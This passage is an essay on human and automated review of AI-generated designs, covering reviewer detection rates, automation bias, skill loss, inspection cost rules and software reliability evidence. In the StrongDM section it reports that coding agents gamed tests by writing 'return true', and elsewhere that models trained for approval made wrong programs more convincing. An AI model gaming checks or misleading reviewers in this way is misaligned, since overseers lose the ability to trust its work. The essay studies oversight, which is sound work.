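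The survey doesn't show why the figure fell. One possible reason is that chips now contain more processors and software and must meet more safety and security requirements. Many participants also worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right, so a change in who answered could account for part of the drop. There is little reason to blame AI-generated designs. In the same survey, 82.8% of participants used AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly (Siemens EDA, *AI in Functional Verification*, 2026).

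The result still gives reason to doubt that a large enough checking budget will solve the problem. These companies employ specialists, use simulators and proof tools, and stand to lose a lot of money when a chip fails, yet nearly all of them need more than one attempt. If AI agents let them start more designs, they will need more of this checking, much of which is slow even without human involvement. Tschand and colleagues point out that testing a single option in hardware design can require a detailed simulation or a physical measurement.

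### How many planted faults reviewers find

Researchers can measure a reviewer's detection rate, the share of faults she catches, by giving her a program whose faults they already know. In 1978 Glenford Myers asked 59 experienced professionals to look for the 15 known faults in a small program, using several methods. On average, people working alone found only about a third of them. Reading the code worked about as well as running it. Results varied greatly between individuals, and pairs who worked separately and then pooled their findings did best.

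In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and they found 2.33 on average. More experienced developers did not reliably find more.

Reviewers may also pay less attention to files that come later, and so miss faults in them. Enrico Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two faults in different files of one change and switched the order of the files for half of their 106 participants. The order made no difference to whether participants found one fault, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. An engineer who reads the valve controller's files in alphabetical order may therefore be less likely to notice that the broken-wire routine is missing from a file called "wiring", which would come near the end.

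Larissa Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review code that contained a security vulnerability. Reviewers told to focus on security were about eight times as likely to find it. A checklist, even one tailored to the vulnerability, brought no significant further improvement. This supports Wentworth's view that much of the difficulty is knowing what to ask, though here one sentence of instruction was enough to overcome it.

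Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect, because some errors are hard for everyone to see. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, 60 students looked for planted errors in a spreadsheet, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If each person had missed errors independently of the others, three people would have caught 1 − 0.37^3, or about 95%.

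### Why people miss rare targets

In all these experiments, every program contained faults and the participants expected to find some. A reviewer checking a good designer's work rarely finds a serious fault, and research on visual search suggests that this makes her more likely to miss one when it is there.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the best-known demonstration in 2005. Volunteers looked at crowded images resembling X-rays of luggage and reported whether each contained a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

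It has two main causes. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Demanding more evidence can be perfectly rational. Let p be the share of designs that are faulty, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed fault. Let L be how many times more likely the evidence is if the design is faulty than if it is sound. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost as low as possible should report a fault when

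L > ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M).

Suppose a reviewer's evidence is L times as likely if a design is faulty as if it is sound. If a missed fault and a false alarm are equally harmful, she should report a fault only when L exceeds 1 if half the designs are faulty, or 99 if 1% are. If a missed fault is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for 1% falls to 1. The ratio of harms is probably far higher for a pressure vessel, so she should report even weak suspicions. In practice, though, she has a reason not to, because a false alarm annoys her colleagues the same day and a missed fault may stay hidden for ten years.

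In simple experiments, people miss some targets because they have got used to pressing "no" and press it by mistake. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that most of the effect disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer. Wolfe and colleagues found that this remedy did not work for harder images. Experts also miss more when targets are rare. In a 2013 study by Karla Evans and colleagues, six radiologists missed 12% of cancers in a test in which half of the mammograms showed cancer. When the researchers slipped the same mammograms into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, radiologists missed 30%.

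The closest evidence on how well people check a design by reading it comes from a study of e-mail. Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock (2018) had participants work through messages of which 20%, 5% or 1% were attacks. People caught a smaller share of the attacks when attacks were rarer. The task involves reading and judgement, so the effect isn't limited to looking at pictures, but it takes far less reasoning than working out what a program will do.

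### Trusting the machine too much

A reviewer who accepts nearly everything from a very reliable AI designer will usually be right. This differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when better evidence is available. People with this bias may overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) tested both errors with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid, and all had instruments that were always correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

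Experienced professionals are less likely than beginners to follow an AI's wrong suggestions, but they still do it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience got about 80% of the ratings right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right and very experienced ones about 45%. Even the very experienced radiologists would have done better on those mammograms if they had ignored the suggestions.

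A reviewer is in a similar position when a valve controller comes with the message "all checks passed". She may have all the code in front of her and still not look for the missing broken-wire routine.

### Whether explanations help

If the AI designer explains its work, the reviewer has more information to judge it by, but the explanation might also persuade her of something false. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures "error verifiability", or how well an AI model's justification lets someone tell whether its answer is right.

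One way to measure how well people check AI answers is to sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judged it correctly without seeing the justification. Raters then see the justification, and the score is the average of the shares of correct judgements in the four groups. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Averaging across the groups prevents raters from scoring well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time, but scores only 0.5 because they caught no errors.

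In one experiment, 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. Each student saw eight answers without a justification and eight with the model's justification. They judged 83.6% correctly without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that justifications do harm, but it shows no sign that they help.

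AI raters that had to answer without first working through the problem improved from 55% to about 85% when they saw the justification. Explanations may therefore help most when the checker can't or doesn't work out the answer herself. An engineer checking a design beyond her own ability is in that position, but she is also least able to notice a subtle mistake.

Across seven models and five sets of questions, Zhu, Truong and colleagues found that justifications from the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on error verifiability, mostly because raters were worse at recognising those models' wrong answers. Stronger models probably make their mistakes on harder questions, and the four groups only partly correct for this. The comparisons also relied on AI raters, whose judgements agreed only moderately with the students'.

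Training may also make mistakes harder to see. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained AI models to win human approval and gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' programs were correct. People accepted about 30% of the incorrect programs written before this training and about 48% of those written after it, although the models had become no better at programming.

Explanations can still be useful if they make checking easier. In five experiments with 731 people, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made participants less likely to accept wrong AI solutions to mazes when following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. For the mathematics problems, rewording a justification didn't help, but adding information from the model's other attempts at the same problem did. Similarly, an engineer can recalculate the detection time in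 "a jump from 8 to 9.2 bar takes 120 ms to detect", whereas "the controller responds promptly" gives her nothing to check.

### Losing the ability to check

Reviewers learn to recognise faults largely by designing things and making mistakes. If AI systems do the designing, fewer people will get this practice.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which was about industrial plants. Engineers automated as much as they could because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators were left with the tasks the engineers could not automate, and they also had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed.

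Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to taking over from a computer and to monitoring it. Skills fade without use, so a former expert may be out of practice when she has to take over, and the situation is then likely to be unusual and difficult. Experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she is badly suited to checking those decisions as they happen.

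She also noticed that the first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running the plants by hand, so their successors might not have the same knowledge. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The same could hold for engineers who approve designs, since today's reviewers learned their trade by writing code and drawing circuits.

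Two Anthropic researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested part of this in a randomised trial published in January 2026, which Heidari and Mohseni cite. In the trial, 52 mostly junior developers worked with a new software library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to review.

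Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do well on the quiz, while those who handed over the coding did badly. But the developers chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have done well because they were keener to learn. The trial covered a single session, so it can't show whether the gap would grow or close over months of work.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern among nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Students who practised with an ordinary AI chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results even more and did not significantly lower exam scores.

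The people in these trials were still learning. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is thinner and comes mainly from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain some of the fall. The fall is still worrying, because finding growths in an image is very similar to finding faults in a design.

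### Better designs and worse reviewers

Together these findings suggest that reviewers will catch a smaller share of faults as AI designs improve. Faults will be rarer, reviewers will have good reason to trust the AI, and fewer reviewers will have learned to design things themselves.

The detection rate can fall even if reviewers don't change, because designers may stop making obvious mistakes first. Suppose 1,000 designs contain 50 obvious faults, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 20%. They catch 55% overall. A better designer makes only 5 obvious mistakes and 25 subtle ones. The same reviewers now catch 9.5 faults out of 30 on average, or 32%.

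A lower detection rate doesn't mean more faults get through. The table applies the miss rates from the 2005 luggage experiment to 1,000 designs, each with at most one fault.

| Share of designs that are faulty | Faulty designs | Share that reviewers miss | Faulty designs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Reviewers get worse at catching faults from row to row, but the designs improve faster, so fewer faults reach the plant. But more faults could get through if the number of designs also grows. If a better designer cuts the defect rate from 10% to 1% and produces ten times as many designs, the number of faulty designs stays the same, but reviewers miss 30 of them instead of 16.

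These miss rates are not reliable estimates for engineering. The low-prevalence effect is well established for luggage screening and mammograms, and there is some evidence for it in e-mail, but for code, drawings and plant layouts it is mostly an inference. A design review takes minutes or hours instead of seconds, and the reviewer reasons about what the design will do. She also usually finds something. Mika Mäntylä and Casper Lassenius found in 2009 that about three-quarters of the problems code reviewers noticed affected how easy the code was to maintain rather than what it did. Finding many small problems might keep a reviewer alert, or it might make her feel that she has done her job.

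To test directly how a reviewer handles 20 faulty designs when only 1% are faulty, researchers would have to give her 2,000 designs. At an hour each, that would take her about a year.

Companies could instead learn a lot by testing their own reviewers. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, which makes threats less rare and shows how many each screener catches. Wolfe and colleagues also found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards. An engineering company could plant known faults in some of the designs it sends to reviewers, as long as it reliably removes them before anyone builds anything. The planted faults would have to resemble those the AI designer makes, and if the designer is very good, the company may have few real examples to copy.

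## The argument that checking stops paying once designs are reliable

Whether a design review is worth the money depends on its cost, the defect rate, the loss that a defective design causes, and the reviewers' detection rate. A company can measure the detection rate by planting faults. As AI designers improve, the defect rate falls, and below some level a review costs more than it saves.

### The cost rule

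Let p be the defect rate, d the detection rate, L the loss from one defective design and c the cost of checking one design. Without a check, the expected loss per design is p × L. With a check, the company pays c and still suffers the losses from the defects that the check misses, so its expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The second figure is smaller than the first when

p × d × L > c.

This assumes that fixing a fault before deployment costs little, and that reviewers neither reject sound designs nor damage them.

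Suppose a review costs $500 and catches 60% of defects. If 1% of designs are defective and each defective design does $50,000 of damage, a review saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × $50,000 = $300, which is $200 less than it costs. For the relief-valve controller of a large plant, where one design in a million is defective and a defect causes a $1 billion loss, the same review saves an average of $600. That is $100 more than it costs, even though the defect rate is 10,000 times lower.

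No single defect rate therefore makes checking unnecessary. The break-even rate, c / (d × L), is about 1.7% in the first case and one in 1.2 million in the second. In the billion-dollar case, the review only narrowly pays for itself. People miss more faults when faults are rare, and if the detection rate fell below 50%, the review would cost more than it saved.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves a variant of the rule in which every item still has a fixed chance r of being wrong after review. Review is then worthwhile only if the defect rate is higher than r + c/L. If r is 0.5%, reviewing the work of a designer that is wrong 0.2% of the time makes things worse, even if the review is free. This could happen if reviewers sometimes change things that were already right.

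### Deming's all-or-none rule

The American statistician W. Edwards Deming worked out a similar rule for companies that buy parts. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, the company divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. It should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is above this ratio, and none if the share is below it.

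Inspecting only some of the parts is never cheaper than the better of these two options. Suppose inspection costs k1 per part, a missed bad part costs k2, and the company inspects a fraction f of its parts. Its average cost per part is f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2. This is linear in f, so it is lowest when the company inspects either every part or none. Deming's rule is the cost rule with a detection rate of 100%.

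In one of his examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a finished set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual figure was 0.015%, so the company was wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or almost $18 on a set with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later cost $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

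Deming assumed that a final test would catch every faulty product before it left the factory, so the worst outcome was the cost of a repair. But a fault in a valve controller may go undetected until the vessel bursts.

He also assumed that the defect rate was steady, which a company can know only if it keeps inspecting some parts. In 1985, Emmanuel Papadakis applied the rule to several manufacturing cases and found that it matched what companies did. In several of them, though, the process never became good enough for the company to stop inspecting everything. A steady rate is harder to establish when AI produces the designs, because a company that switches to a new model is in effect changing suppliers.

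Deming's best-known advice was to stop depending on inspection and build quality in from the start. But according to *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (Baudin, 2012), he made exceptions for work in which mistakes are "inevitable but intolerable", such as calculations in a bank. He also made an exception for manufacturing integrated circuits. Chip makers still test their chips before selling them, which is probably one reason the television maker received so few bad ones.

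### Checking only the doubtful designs

Deming's rule treats all parts alike, but a company may be able to tell which designs are more likely to be faulty. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 designs are of an unfamiliar kind with a defect rate of 8.2%, and the other 900 have a rate of 0.2%. The overall rate is 1%, at which the $500 review isn't worth its cost. But before subtracting that cost, a review saves an average of $2,460 on each unfamiliar design and $60 on each of the others, so the company should review only the unfamiliar ones.

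This works only if something separates the two groups. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much of an AI tool's output people had to check to keep errors below 1% in tasks such as extracting figures from fund documents. When the tool didn't indicate its confidence, they had to check everything. When it cited its sources and stated its confidence, they had to check 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share only to 44%, took 2.3 times as long as the plain version, and kept errors within the limit in only 16 set-ups.

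### How careful checkers respond to better designs

A reviewer can also spend less time on each design instead of skipping some. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) works out how long a sensible person would spend checking an AI-written draft. If the draft contains an error, finding it takes five minutes on average. Fixing it then takes ten minutes, while an error that gets through takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later, so catching one saves 590.

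In each minute of checking, the chance of finding an error is one fifth of the chance that an undiscovered one remains. Another minute is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding an error in it, multiplied by 590 minutes, exceeds one minute. The worker should therefore stop when the chance of a remaining error falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%.

This takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI model makes the work faster but the result no more reliable, until the model's error rate drops below 0.85% and the worker stops checking. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how people find errors, but it shows how a company could follow the cost rule perfectly and see no improvement in safety for years while its AI designer improved tenfold.

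Underestimating the error rate loses more time than overestimating it. With the same figures and a 10% error rate, a worker who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is loses 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time later lost to the errors, while one who believes it is a tenth as reliable as it is loses 7 minutes. Anyone unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards checking too much.

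Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When the prompt stated the true error rate, the reviewer checked either nearly everything or nearly nothing, switching close to the break-even point, much as Deming recommended. When the prompt gave an error rate that was a tenth of the true one, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

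AI reviewers don't always handle penalties for errors so sensibly. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four AI code reviewers were given a prompt with a high penalty for wrong approvals, and all four did worse than rejecting everything would have. They did better when a prompt with equal penalties asked for the probability that the code was right and ordinary software then applied the penalty rule. Even so, this method approved at most 2.25% of the code.

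### More designs and more defective ones

The cost rule applies to one design at a time, so it may not show the total effect across all designs. Suppose AI raises a company's output a thousandfold while the defect rate falls a hundredfold. The table uses the $500 review, the 60% detection rate and the $50,000 loss from the first example.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Designs per year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
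| Defect rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Defective designs | 10 | 100 |
| Damage without review | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of reviewing everything | $500,000 | $500 million |
| Damage that review would prevent | $300,000 | $3 million |

The company now deploys ten times as many defective designs as before, but the case for reviewing each design is much weaker. A check is now worth doing only if it costs less than $3 per design.

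This may still be a good outcome. If each design is worth $100 to its users, a million designs bring $100 million in benefits and cause $5 million in damage. But the people who suffer the damage may not be the ones who benefit, and a town that used to have one serious accident every ten years may not accept one every year, even though each design has become safer.

### StrongDM's software factory

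StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can use a firm's computer systems, has put the argument into practice. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), by its co-founder Justin McCarthy, describes a three-person team whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. People write specifications and describe how customers would use the product, and AI agents do the rest.

The agents soon began to cheat, for example by writing "return true", which passes a narrow test whatever the software is supposed to do. The team responded by writing scenarios that describe a user's task from start to finish, and often stored them outside the code that the agents work on. An AI model judges the results, and the team measures "satisfaction", the share of runs through the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

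The agents also built working imitations of outside services such as Slack, Google Drive and the login service Okta. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in the real services. Willison (2026) saw a demonstration in October 2025 and explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. He admired the copies but was surprised that anyone would build security software this way.

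StrongDM still checks its software, but it has replaced human review with a large amount of automated testing. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 per engineer per day on AI has room for improvement. Willison calculates that this comes to about $20,000 a month and says he would find the approach much less interesting at that price. One program the team released has about 32,000 lines of code, which a person reading 300 lines an hour could review in about 107 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost roughly as much as 11 days of the suggested AI spending for one engineer. A single review is affordable, but the reviewer would have to keep up with agents that can rewrite the program every day.

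McCarthy doesn't say how many faults have reached customers, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision meets the cost rule. The possible losses are large because a fault in access software could expose many customers' systems at once.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the AI models that write the code and those that judge it may share blind spots. It also describes three legal gaps. If the software fails, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or StrongDM is liable. Customers have no standard for deciding whether a satisfaction score is high enough. Software contracts still use "AS IS" terms from when people reviewed the code. The article suggests that a confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its scenarios and scores, but says nobody has done so, partly because insurers have no category for such software.

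Others have since adopted similar methods, often called "dark factories" after robot factories that run with the lights off. ZenML's *Building an AI-Powered Software Factory with Autonomous Code Generation and Review* reports that at Twin Sun, a software agency in Nashville, AI approves 70% of pull requests without a person. That figure measures how much human work the agency avoids, not how many of the approved changes were faulty. According to AI Engineering Explorer's *Dark Software Factory*, an OpenAI team that used the approach warned others not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

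BCG Platinion's *The Dark Software Factory* says the method is now good and cheap enough for large companies, to which the consultancy sells services. Tessl's *Dark Factory* calls the method real for a handful of tiny elite teams but contested as a general model.

Osmani, in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, points out that every step in a software factory except human review costs almost nothing. He still wants people to review code, but only where they are most needed, such as when automated checks break down (*Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, 2026). *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) likewise predicts that companies will automate low-risk checks and save people's attention for high-risk ones, which is what the cost rule recommends when the stakes differ.

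### Why skipping checks can pay the firm

A company applying the cost rule will count only the losses it has to pay for, which may be a small part of the total. Suppose the plant with the billion-dollar controller belongs to a company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 million. The $500 review saves society $600 but saves the company only $60, so it is profitable for the company to skip it.

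Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of a whole economy in which this happens. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. In the model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and knowledge grow, and firms hand the task to AI once that costs less than a human wage. Verifying the result costs

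w × t / S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the truth about the result comes out, and S is the expert's experience. Firms verify a task only if this cost is within their checking budget.

Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks more cheaply than people, and experts can affordably verify 30%. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of computing power doubles the share AI can do more cheaply and leaves the share experts can verify unchanged. After two doublings, AI can do 80% of tasks more cheaply, and at least 50% of all tasks are in what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where automating is cheap and verifying is too expensive.

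Catalini and colleagues expect the share that people can verify to shrink, because junior staff who no longer do routine work will never become experts. In their model, halving people's practice eventually halves their experience, which doubles the cost of verification if wages stay the same. But elsewhere in the paper they suppose that experts' pay rises faster than their experience, in which case losing experience would make verification cheaper. The model therefore doesn't establish whether verification would cost more or less, although less experienced reviewers would presumably also miss more.

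Each firm in the model chooses the checking budget that minimises the total it pays for checks and damage. It spends more on checking when it is liable for more of the damage or deploys more AI agents, and less when the agents' behaviour is closer to what people want. This last effect is the model's version of the argument that checking stops paying once designs are reliable. If the firm is liable for none of the damage, it checks as little as it can, however unreliable its agents are.

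Firms also benefit from each other's checks, for example when one finds a common fault, so each has a reason to leave the checking to others. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms pay for more of the damage, and public records of failures. MIT Sloan, where Catalini works, notes that firms often release AI-written code that people haven't managed to review fully.

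The same incentive affects individual employees. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a change as a cost-benefit decision by the reviewer. If the consequences of a missed fault seem remote, a quick look is the rational choice even for someone who means to be careful. A company's reviews could therefore satisfy the cost rule on paper while providing much less checking than the company paid for.

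### Whether checking has to take human time

In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the gap keeps widening only if verification remains tied to human time. Growing review queues at software companies suggest that human review is limited in this way. But the formula uses a fixed time for each task to find out whether the work is correct, and engineers can often shorten that time. For example, a test can show in milliseconds that a plant's controller ignores a reading of exactly 9.0 bar, without anyone running the plant for thirty years. Formal proofs are also getting easier to produce.

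Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are easy to verify. In their model, firms can also use AI to check AI, at a cost that falls as computing power grows. But they assume that shared blind spots make AI drift much faster from what people want. Their pessimism about AI checkers depends heavily on how much faster, which they don't estimate.

The measurements so far are mixed. Anand, who builds AI tools for business clients, compared two models' errors and found a correlation of about 20%, so the second usually got right what the first got wrong. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), however, even the AI reviewers' combined findings matched only 56.7% of the errors the experimenter had planted.

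Improving reliability is mainly an argument against expensive checks, because a cheap enough check can be worth running even if it catches only about half of all faults. One of Anand's tools checks a contract for about 3 cents. If a 3-cent check caught 56.7% of faults in a design, and each fault cost $50,000, it would be worth running until the defect rate fell to about one in a million. The $500 human review stops being worth its cost once the defect rate falls to 1.7%.

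A cheap check also makes an expensive one less valuable, because a second check is worth only the additional faults it catches. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this version of the cost rule for chains of AI agents. For the billion-dollar controller, the expected loss without any check is $1,000. If the 3-cent check removes 56.7% of that loss, $433 remains, so even a perfect human reviewer would not be worth $500.

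But the AI checker may be much worse at catching an AI designer's mistakes than at catching planted errors. If it catches only 10% of the designer's mistakes, $900 of expected loss remains, and a human who catches 60% of the remaining faults saves $540. Whether to use human review then depends on how often the designer and checker make the same mistakes, which a company can't learn from either one's overall error rate.

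### Losses that are small, shared or permanent

The economic argument is strongest for a program such as one that schedules a company's deliveries. A fault costs perhaps $200, someone notices within a day, and an engineer restores the old version in minutes. A $500 review would cost more than it saved even if every such program were faulty. If the company deploys 10,000 of them, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year, it can expect about 100 failures, rarely more than 130, and can budget $20,000 a year for them. Using the programs also checks them cheaply, because each failure shows the company what to fix.

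When many sites share a design, one fault can cause losses at all of them, so finding it is worth more. Suppose 500 plants each have a controller with a one in 10,000 chance of a fault that would cost the plant $1 million. If the plants use 500 separate designs with independent faults, each $500 review saves only $60 on average and isn't worth doing. If they all use the same design, one review covers every plant and saves $30,000 on average.

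These two cases are hard to tell apart when the designer is an AI. The 500 controllers may look different and still contain the same mistake because one AI model wrote them all. A company that considers each controller separately will decide 500 times that review isn't worth it, although the same mistake could affect all the plants. Deming's all-or-none rule is also poor advice here, because reviewing a handful of the controllers might reveal a mistake that they all share.

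Expected cost is a poor guide to losses that nobody can recover from. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $500 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $50,000, but a company worth $100 million could survive losing $50,000 and not $500 million. People buy fire insurance even though the premiums exceed the average payout, and a company can reasonably pay more for a check than the check saves on average if it prevents ruin. Insurance can spread independent losses over many customers, but if those customers all use the same faulty design, the insurer may face all their claims at once. If people could die, expected costs can't be compared until someone puts a price on their lives, and those at risk may reject both the price and the idea of setting one.

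Sometimes neither checking nor skipping the check is acceptable. One of Anand's clients wanted AI to remove personal information from 3 million images without a single leak. Anand calculated that a process that was 99.9% reliable could still leave personal information in 3,000 images. He turned the job down because a review that caught 60% of those would still have left 1,200, and a leak can't be undone.

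A company can also spend money on limiting the damage. A spring-loaded valve would protect the pressure vessel from faults in the controller, including those that no reviewer would have found. Each fault would then cause a smaller loss, so reviewing the software would be worth less.

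## How much evidence of reliability is needed before checking can stop

To use the cost rule, a company has to know its defect rate, which it can only estimate from past designs. If 300 AI-written controllers in a row have been sound, the rate may be zero, but a designer that gets one design in 200 wrong would also produce 300 sound designs in a row about 22% of the time.

### The rule of three

If every design has the same chance p of being defective, independently of the others, then the chance that n designs in a row are all sound is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p if results this good would occur less than 5% of the time at that value. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

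p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, an engineer who sees no failures in n independent trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 300 sound controllers support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 would support a rate below 0.1%. The company would need about three million faultless designs to support a rate below one in a million.

The rule also works for hours of operation. Demonstrating a limit of one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once cuts this to about 342 years.

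The result is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A designer that has produced only 300 designs, all without failure, gets the same 1% limit whether it is perfect or has been lucky.

### Software that must almost never fail

The limit of one failure per billion hours comes from civil aviation, where it applies to failures that could destroy an aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met the limit would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

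In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software to a standard ten times as strict. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they considered a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

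Repairing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs whose failure rates had dropped as programmers removed bugs, and assumed the trend would continue. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military system they examined, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long.

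They also give a formula for someone who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time T without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time t is

T / (T + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. To be 95% sure of one more year without failure, its owner would need to have already seen 19 such years.

These results are less discouraging for a relief valve, which has to work only when something goes wrong, so engineers can count its failures per emergency instead of per hour. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 emergencies. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated accidents without a failure would support that figure, and would take about eight hours at one second each.

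Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt had moved to the simulator and to whatever decides if each test has passed. For example, if pressure never rises faster than 5 bar per second in the simulated accidents, 30 million passes are no evidence about a reaction that raises it by 10 bar per second. They also objected to readers who thought they had set one numerical limit for all software, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

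### Combining tests with other evidence

The formula T / (T + t) assumes that nobody has looked inside the program. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference that can be used when somebody has. If engineers are already 95% confident that a system contains no faults, then n hours of testing without a failure make it likely that the system will run for about another 10n hours without failing, instead of another n.

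A second method, bootstrapping, gathers the evidence in stages, so a new aircraft type doesn't need evidence for a billion hours when it enters service. In the first year only a few aircraft fly, perhaps for 100,000 hours in total, and 10,000 hours of testing would be enough for that year. Ten copies could complete those tests in six weeks. The first year of service then counts as evidence for the second, when more aircraft are flying.

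Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, has criticised bootstrapping that relies on tests and experience alone, and also notes that it exposes early users to more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the estimated risk is higher at first, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the start.

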